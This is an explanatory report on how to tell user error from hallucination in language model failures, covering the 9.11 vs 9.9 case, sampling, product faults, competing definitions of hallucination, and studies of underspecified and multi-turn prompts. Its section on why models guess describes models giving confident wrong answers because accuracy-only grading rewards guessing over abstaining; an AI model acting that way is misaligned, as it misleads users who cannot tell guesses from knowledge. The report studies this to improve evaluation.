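# User Error or Hallucination? How to Classify Language Model Failures on Simple Tasks

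## Two explanations for a wrong answer

Large language models, the programs that generate text replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get some easy questions wrong. People tend to conclude either that the user asked badly, a "skill issue" in internet slang, or that the model "hallucinated", which roughly means it presented something false as true. Each explanation is sometimes right, but often neither is, and a person who settles on the wrong one may spend a long time on a fix that cannot work.

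The standard example is which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. The answer is 9.9, because 9.9 equals 9.90. Chen's *Maths test stumps AI models* traced the question's spread in July 2024 to a televised singing contest in China, where one singer beat another by 13.8 per cent of the online vote to 13.11. Some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number, a commenter suggested asking an AI, and the AIs gave different answers. *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* (Zhang, 2024) reported that eight of 12 popular models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. Newer models do better on this question, and all four in Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll of 2026 models, answered it correctly. However, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still found failures "even in seemingly simple scenarios", in the same year that language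 models proved major theorems.

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, treated the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as a striking case of hallucination because the replies sounded plausible but were false. Zhu (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, attributed the error to an ambiguous question, writing on the blog of a company that sells a tool for testing prompts (the text a user gives a model). Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and Matthew 9:11 comes after Matthew 9:9, so without context the model has to guess which ordering the user means. Zhu suggested beginning the question with "In maths".

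Some evidence supports this explanation. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi answered wrongly at first, then correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". The log *Which one is larger?* (2025) began as a record of which models fail on such pairs, but after a reply from GPT-5 its author added that the question was "poorly designed".

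But if adding a phrase corrects the answer, that does not prove the original question was flawed. Few people who see two bare numbers and the words "which is bigger" think of software releases. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yang, Hu and colleagues list the same mistake by GPT-4o alongside a wrong addition and a wrong multiplication, as evidence that language models handle numbers imperfectly. On that reading, neither popular explanation fits, because the user asked a fair question and the model made nothing up but was weak at this kind of task.

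"Skill issue" comes from video games. According to Know Your Meme's *Skill Issue / Simply a Difference in Skill*, players used it to tell opponents gently that they were bad at the game. Its exact origin is unknown, but the site presumes that it started on the streaming platform Twitch and dates its first spread on social media to September 2020. Players soon used it ironically when a bug or poor game balance had plainly caused the loss. The Daily Dot notes that the meaning has since widened. In AI, people now say it about themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, remarked that "everything is a skill issue" in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, a podcast interview about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, covered the interview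 in March 2026.

The phrase "skill issue" doesn't specify who lacks the skill. It could be a model that cannot compare decimals or, in a way, a company that ships a broken update. Here it means what Karpathy seems to have intended, a user's lack of skill in writing prompts or choosing a tool for the job. A plainer name for this is user error. *Hallucination as a User Error* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) predicts that users will be blamed for both bad prompts and poor choices of tool.

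### How a model produces an answer

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic puts a token for its model Claude at about 3.5 characters of English. A model therefore receives a word as one or a few tokens rather than as individual letters, and it may receive a number such as 9.11 as several tokens. All the model does is compute a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

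A conversation has to take the form of such a sequence too, so the chat template wraps each message in hidden markers that show whether it comes from the user, the model or the "system". The system message, or system prompt, usually comes first and contains instructions for how the model should act. In a consumer chatbot, the company writes it and the user normally never sees it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives the example of two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A developer who runs a model with the wrong template can therefore get nonsense in reply to a good prompt.

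Picking the next token usually involves chance. This step is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one scores a point higher than the other. The model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2, and 99.3% at 0.2. At low temperature, the model "behaves as if very confident", in the words of a University of New Mexico teaching page. Its answers become more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the wrong token scores higher, a low temperature makes the error nearly certain.

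At ordinary settings, a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. This may be why users in the OpenAI forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible* reported different results, though a change to the model could also explain it. Even a temperature of 0 does not make results fully repeatable, as Real Python points out, and some newer models don't let developers change the temperature. For Claude Opus 5, the API (the interface developers' programs use to reach the model) rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. A screenshot of one wrong reply is therefore weak evidence of how often the model errs.

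Token order also matters. Each token depends only on what precedes it, so a model that states its answer first cannot draw on the explanation it writes afterwards. Xie noticed that every wrong reply to the decimal question opened with the answer. Claude got the question right when asked plainly but wrong when told to give the answer before the reasoning. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before the visible reply. Whether this mode runs can depend on a default the user never looked at. According to Anthropic, a request that omits the setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5.

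A model can also pass part of the work to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that it writes and runs. Chen reported that Alibaba's Qwen used a Python interpreter to answer the decimal question in 2024. The answer then came from arithmetic rather than a prediction about what text usually follows.

People use a product, which consists of a model plus a system prompt, a template, a reasoning setting, sometimes tools, and software that decides how much of the earlier conversation to send to the model each time. Two products that run on the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

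### Six possible causes

An error can enter at almost any of these points, and an answer can also look wrong because somebody marked it wrongly. The candidates are:

- A defective prompt: the request omits or misstates something that the right answer depends on.
- Fabrication: the model makes up content with no basis in its input or in anything it learned, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist.
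- A capability gap: the model cannot do the task reliably under any reasonable prompt.
- A recoverable error: the same model corrects its wrong answer when someone asks in equivalent words, with no added information.
- A fault in the product: the software around the model degrades its replies.
- A scoring error: the grader or the answer key marks an acceptable answer wrong, or a wrong one right.

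"User error or hallucination" covers only two of the six categories, the defective prompt and the fabrication. A looser use of "hallucination" would also include capability gaps and recoverable errors, but the word would then no longer help anyone decide what to do next. Willison quoted a complaint that people now call any error a hallucination, "rendering the term worthless". The narrow sense hardly applies to some kinds of task. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of real-world calculations, hallucinations and refusals came to 1% or less, and the errors were mainly rounding and arithmetic slips.

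Some of the six are hard to distinguish using a single exchange. The users in TechNode's report got the right answer when they added "in terms of numerical value". Their success is equally consistent with a defective prompt, which lacked the information in that phrase, and a recoverable error, which almost any change of wording might have fixed.

Users can easily mistake a product fault for their own error, because nothing on the screen has to change. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. On March 26, it shipped an update that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for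 an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Developers who used the models directly through the API did not have these problems. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that other users "assumed the problem was their own". A strict judge could still call part of the problem user error, since most users left the effort setting at medium when they could have raised it by hand. That argument does not apply to the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) covers an earlier episode, in which bugs in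 Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's output.

Scoring errors are probably easier to overlook. Zhu asked several models "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", where the right answer is 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that answer, but its explanation confused version numbers with decimals. A grader that checks only the number would pass this reply and count it as evidence that the model understands version numbers, despite the confused explanation.

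The cause matters because each one needs a different fix. If the prompt is defective, the user can rewrite it. If the model makes up facts, a search engine or a document from the user can provide the real ones. A different model or a calculator gets around a capability gap. Only the company can fix a fault in its product, and if the grader is wrong, the model doesn't need fixing.

Rewording the question may be enough to fix a recoverable error, and it takes almost no effort. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The correction methods worked far better on errors that a rewording could fix than on errors that survived every rewording. Kim and colleagues also reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from major conferences. In 15% of them, the researchers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge,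 and in most of those (11% of the 91) they had never tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would remove the error.

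## What counts as a hallucination

The 91 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed all have "hallucination" in their titles, but they don't all study the same kind of error. In some, a summary that adds a true fact missing from the original counts as a hallucination. In others, only false statements count, and a stricter group excludes false statements that the model hedged. Whether a wrong answer about 9.11 and 9.9 is a hallucination depends on which definition is used.

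### Unfaithful, false or just wrong

The oldest definition comes from work on programs that summarize text, translate it or turn data into sentences. These programs all start from a source, so a checker can compare the output with it. In a widely used survey, Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) quotes this as their most inclusive and standard definition.

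That survey, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), separates two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In the survey's example, a generated sentence gave a team's record as 18-4 although the data listed five losses. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source doesn't contain, so the source can neither confirm nor refute it. The addition may well be true. If a model summarizes an article about a mayor and puts in the mayor's correct age, which the article never mentions, that is an extrinsic hallucination. One of the papers in Kim and colleagues' review, by Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), is even called *Hallucinated but Factual!*

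The two kinds can be hard to separate. In 2025 the developer Simon Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a PDF with one white page and one black page and asked it to describe the images. The model described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a sitting cat. The leaf contradicts the white page, but it also adds something to an empty page.

Some researchers also count omissions as hallucinations, which differs greatly from the everyday sense of the word. *Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) covers both "fact fabrication", claims that the supplied text doesn't support, and "fact omission", the failure to present claims that the text does support.

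People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, so later definitions compare the reply with the world instead. Many taxonomies now distinguish factuality errors, which are false about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from a supplied text or the user's instructions. The older terms are still in use, but their meanings have changed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The mayor's correct age is an extrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' sense but not a hallucination in this one, so two papers that report an extrinsic hallucination rate may have measured different things.

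Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) builds on a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement in the body of documents the training text comes from. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true. Repeating a mistake from Wikipedia would not count as a hallucination.

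The widest definitions cover nearly any error. *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) describes a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries, and its list of hallucinations includes references to database content that doesn't exist, ignored instructions, typos and syntax errors. "For convenience", it also includes deviations caused by sampling and errors caused by minor changes to the prompt. This definition may suit an engineer who plans to fix them all with the same methods. But it makes it impossible to separate user error from hallucination, because an error caused by the user's wording already counts as a hallucination.

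Mike Caulfield, who is known for the SIFT method of checking online claims, complained in his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, that this habit made the word worthless. Willison quoted the complaint in September 2025. Caulfield wanted to keep the word for what it first described, "stuff made up out of nothing", with no basis in the model's sources or in anything one could infer from them. His example was a photograph that Google's AI Mode usually identified correctly but sometimes got wrong. Willison explained that the wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that contained misinformation.

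Kim and colleagues narrow the term differently, to confident incorrect responses. They count a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that fluency is no longer a useful criterion, since nearly all model output is fluent, but that a false statement is more dangerous without a hedge because the reader has no cue to check it. Their definition concerns only the text of the reply, so "9.11" counts as confident even if the model was almost equally likely to pick the other number.

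### Fabrication and confabulation

Some researchers would rather drop the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, and Kalai and colleagues, who keep the term, concede that a model's false statements are fundamentally different. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of researchers' views in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication", which reflects a concern that models make up responses without sufficient grounds. In ordinary English, though, a person who fabricates evidence means to deceive someone. "Confabulation" avoids that suggestion because it is a clinical term for the false stories that some patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive.

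However, "confabulation" now has conflicting definitions as well. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists across every equivalent wording of the question they try. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent when someone repeats the question. A wrong date that a model gives every time is a confabulation in the first sense but lacks the instability of the second. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different dates, all wrong. That fits the second sense, and would also fit the first if no rewording produced the right date. "Persistent error" is a clearer name for what Kim and colleagues mean.

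### Five cases

The table below applies the definitions to particular replies, which makes them easier to compare. The model states every answer without hedging. The user asked for facts in the first four cases and for an exact copy of a table with a blank cell in the last.

| Reply | Unfaithful to a source | False about the world | Any error | Confident error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
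| Invented citation | No source to compare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9.11 called larger than 9.9 | Only if the prompt is a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miscounted letter | Only if the prompt is a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faithful summary of a false web page | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blank cell filled with a plausible figure | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Depends on the answer key | Yes |

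An invented citation is the least disputed example of a hallucination and has had the most visible consequences. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions about court filings that contain AI-made content of this kind. Willison counted 116 cases in it on May 25, 2025 and 168 on July 3.

A miscounted letter is harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the user's prompt, because the word is in the prompt. By the same reasoning, a wrong decimal comparison contradicts the two numbers in the question. But the prompt doesn't state the count or the order. The model has to work them out, and if every failure to do so contradicts the prompt, then every wrong sum is an intrinsic hallucination. Xie calls the decimal error a hallucination,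 which is correct under the broad definitions but wrong under Caulfield's, because the model didn't invent a source, person or event.

A real case like the false web page occurred in December 2024, when Google's AI overview described a film called *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, including its directors, plot and release date. The film didn't exist, and the details came from a wiki where fans invent sequels. Willison first called this a hallucination, but some readers objected that the model had done its job by summarizing the text that Google's system gave it. He agreed that it was "not a classic LLM hallucination" but held that the overview system as a whole had hallucinated, since it gave users false information. Both positions make sense, because the model was faithful to its source, but the product should have detected that the source was fan fiction. A better model given the same page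 and instructions might not have helped.

The blank cell is the hardest of the five cases to classify. If a model fills in a missing sales figure with a number close to its neighbours, that number is unfaithful to the table even if it happens to be right, and possibly nobody can check whether it is. Whether it is also a confident error depends on whether the answer key treats the true figure or the blank as correct. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that read images, settles a similar problem in advance by asking about details that are missing or illegible. A reply that admits the gap, refuses or expresses uncertainty is therefore acceptable, and one that supplies a specific name or number is a hallucination.

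The columns for falsehood and confident error look almost the same only because none of these replies contains a hedge. "Maybe 9.11, but I'm not sure" would be a factual error under falsehood but not a hallucination under confident error. This report uses "hallucination" broadly to mean a wrong or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. The term covers both the wrong comparison and the invented citation, and does not imply a cause for either.

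### What hallucination papers measure

Kim and colleagues sorted the 91 papers, all about text and published between 2021 and 2025, by how they defined hallucination. Forty percent counted any factually incorrect output, whether confident or hesitant. Another 35% counted only errors that were confident or plausible. A further 21% counted output that was unfaithful to a supplied text, and the remaining 4% counted responses that contradicted themselves. They gave each paper a single label, so the figures can't show how many papers mixed two definitions.

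Before describing its own proposal, the team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but misapplies it. The sample is small, and it is easy to agree that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished. The finding that only four did so in their own work is harder to dismiss, because respondents were reporting a shortcoming in their own papers.

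The definition of hallucination affects how to read a published result. Suppose two models each answer the same half of a test correctly. On the other half, one says "I don't know" and the other gives confident wrong answers. Their accuracy is identical. If "I don't know" is graded as incorrect and every incorrect output counts as a hallucination, their hallucination rates are also identical, although the second model is much more likely to mislead someone.

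### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training pushes models towards the second kind of behaviour. They try to explain how false statements arise with a statistical argument, and why those statements persist with an argument about grading.

The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Imagine that the collection contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Now use the model as a classifier. Give it a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are false, picked at random from E. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

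err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false statement appears in the test with how often the model generates it. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. Rejected true statements also lead to errors. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. The true ones can account for only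 a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how much is missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly in the data.

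*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references, a prominent kind of hallucination, don't fit it well, because publications are usually mentioned many times and few references should appear only once. They suggest that the problem is poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. They also attribute miscounted letters to poor representation, in that case because the model receives tokens and not letters.

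The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished chatbot. It applies to calibrated pretrained models, and later training can change how often a model answers. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

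Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that they often don't. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and its expected score for abstaining is 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, is worth more than an honest "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

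A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) Take a model that is 30% likely to be right. A guess is worth 0.3 points on an ordinary test, −0.4 with a penalty of 1 and −1.8 with a penalty of 3. At 80% the same three scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so it should answer every time.

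Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and avoid guessing when they are. They call this an open rubric.

An experiment in the *Nature* version tested how scoring rules affect the case for a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard on, the model answered each question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer who cared about the usual leaderboard would have left the safeguard off. When each wrong answer lost one point, the safeguard improved scores instead,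 and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The comparison at zero penalty slightly favors the safeguard, because there it chose the better of the two answers and never abstained. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard still guessed too often, even though the questions stated the penalty, and they scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

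These results are good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a fix that makes a model more reliable. They are weaker evidence that grading causes models to guess, because the experiment didn't train any model under a different grading rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

Models also differ widely in how readily they abstain when a prompt lets them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 33.6% classified a species that doesn't exist. The rate for individual models ran from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the full gpt-5, so size alone doesn't explain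 the difference. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on this part of the test, so it shows that models can abstain, not that they do so at the right times.

Kalai and colleagues say that their definition of an error doesn't cover mistakes that depend on something the user knew but didn't write down. For example, if someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets a reply about cellphones, nothing in the prompt or the reply reveals the mistake.

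## What counts as user error

Asking about phones when you mean landlines is one of the clearest examples of user error. But people use the term for at least four different mistakes, only two of which concern what the user wrote.

### Four different mistakes

An ambiguous or underspecified request has more than one reasonable reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" Different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014, so a correct answer about one version is wrong for a user who meant another.

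Missing context is a little different, because the request itself may be clear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an AI agent has to write a sales report. One version of the request leaves out which data source is authoritative. The agent can understand what it has to write, but it can't tell which figures to trust. An employee would know, and might find it so obvious that they never thought to write it down.

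A user can also ask the wrong model a good question, or ask the right model in the wrong mode. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, complaining that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, unless they paid for model switching and knew to use it. GPT-5 topped one independent ranking at its high reasoning setting but came below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting.

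Finally, the task may not suit the tool. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten references on a narrow topic has written a clear request, but the model may invent some of them. Rewording the request wouldn't help much. The user needed to know about this risk, and a library catalogue would have been a better choice.

### The argument behind "skill issue"

Spelled out, the case against the user runs as follows:

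1. Another prompt would have worked.
2. The user could reasonably have known that.
3. The original prompt was defective by the standard of a competent human reader.

So the user is at fault.

The evidence for user error is often just a screenshot of a reworded prompt with the right answer under it. At most, this shows that another prompt would have worked, which proves little because it is almost always true. A user could even put the answer in the question. The second attempt may also have succeeded by chance. If the new wording did make the difference, the user may have had no way to predict that, in which case they did nothing wrong.

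Whether a user could have anticipated a failure depends on their experience. A developer who has run the same prompt a thousand times should know its weak points, but someone asking their first question can't. Once people have seen the fix, they can also easily overestimate what the user could have known.

A human reader helps separate bad requests from bad answers. A request is defective if a capable colleague with only the model's information would have to ask something like "which Annie?" before answering. If the colleague would answer the same words correctly, the request is fine and the failure belongs to the model or the product. By this test, a bare question comparing 9.11 and 9.9 is probably fine, though some people disagree.

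The test doesn't work when the user's mistake was a poor choice of model or task, because the wording may be faultless. Whether the user is to blame then depends almost entirely on what they could have known. Someone who knows that a particular model miscounts letters and relies on its count anyway has been careless, even though the question was well worded.

### What happens when a prompt leaves things out

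*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) defines underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In its example, a developer building a trip advisor specifies the tone but forgets to say that it should mention visas. A traveller who follows its advice could reach a border without a visa.

To measure the effect, the team collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, then used scripts and language models to check the outputs against both the stated and the unstated requirements. The language models agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time.

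When a prompt left out a requirement, the three models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met it less accurately, by 22.6% on average and 93.1% in the worst case. But they often met requirements that weren't stated. In 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather.

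For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reliably met the requirement even though the prompt never stated it. A successful rewording therefore doesn't prove that missing information caused the original failure, since the new prompt might have worked without that information.

The same experiments make it harder to say what a developer should have known. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Before that update, a developer could reasonably have left that requirement out of the prompt because the model already met it.

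The developer also can't simply state every requirement. As the number of requirements in a prompt grew from one to 19, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. Yang and colleagues improved results by 4.8% on average with software that worked out which requirements to state or how to state them. They think the problem matters less for ordinary users, who can stop as soon as they have one good answer.

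These models are old, but newer ones also do badly when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In one task, the user asks for a file's line count in the complete version and for a suitable summary in the ambiguous one. In the version with a missing goal, the user names the file without saying what to produce.

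Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted every task three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, 12.5% of the time when the goal was missing, and never when constraints were missing.

Agents with missing constraints finished the job 77.5% of the time, slightly more often than with full instructions, but they scored zero because every run that finished broke a rule the request no longer mentioned. A competent human might guess some of these rules, such as not opening files that contain passwords, but nobody can follow a rule they have no way of knowing. Much of this drop therefore probably counts as user error by the human-reader test.

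### When the information arrives a piece at a time

People often forget details in a request and add them after seeing the reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the answers.

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One is a school maths problem about how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs, making 20 an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model given only the rate and the target would answer three hours. Melting removes eight an hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so the right answer is five hours.

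Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with each model repeating each instruction ten times. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once.

Most of the drop in performance came from spreading the information over several messages. Splitting the instruction into pieces could also have lost information or made the wording clumsy, but when models received all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, their performance was 95.1% of what it had been with the original instruction. In a smaller test with two models, spreading the information over two messages was enough to cause the drop.

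Laban and colleagues also separated what a model can do from how dependably it does it. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answer.

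Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when the instruction was split across messages. It scored 65.3 when the user restated everything in each message and 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end. Lowering the temperature to 0 did little. The team advises asking the model to consolidate everything so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation.

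This is the clearest case in which another prompt would have worked but the user still isn't at fault, because a competent colleague can take in a detail that arrives two minutes late. Some experienced users know to start again. Laban and colleagues recommend this too, but they call their advice "cumbersome" and a patch, and they want developers to make the models reliable instead.

The simulated users never lost patience or misunderstood a reply, and they always supplied all the information eventually, so the researchers suspect that real conversations go worse. The models were also dated by the time the paper won an award at ICLR. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* but judged that the conclusions still applied to current models.

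Later results mostly support that judgment. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team reran the tests on newer models and found a 33% drop instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found relative drops of up to roughly 30% when the user's wishes changed during the conversation. On one set of programming tasks, several agents, including GPT-5.1, reached their limit of 100 tool calls. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested models that look up documents, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

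Researchers disagree about why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability in the models. Having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the losses. This seems to support the "skill issue" view because better instructions helped, but a model wrote those instructions, not the user.

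*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that the gap in understanding can't be the only cause of failure. In 627 test cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more requests that the user had since replaced or withdrawn. Giving the models a correct statement of what the user finally wanted improved the results, but they still did worse than when the task came in a single message. The outdated requests seem to hurt performance even when the final request is clear.

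### Should the model have asked?

If a user mentions Annie without saying which Annie they mean, a colleague who didn't know would ask. If a model guesses instead and gets the answer wrong, the user's omission only partly explains the error.

Su and Cardie tested how often models ask clarifying questions, using 1,000 questions from a dataset in which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time. But when given the same questions to answer, the models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. The models that asked most often, from the Claude family, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

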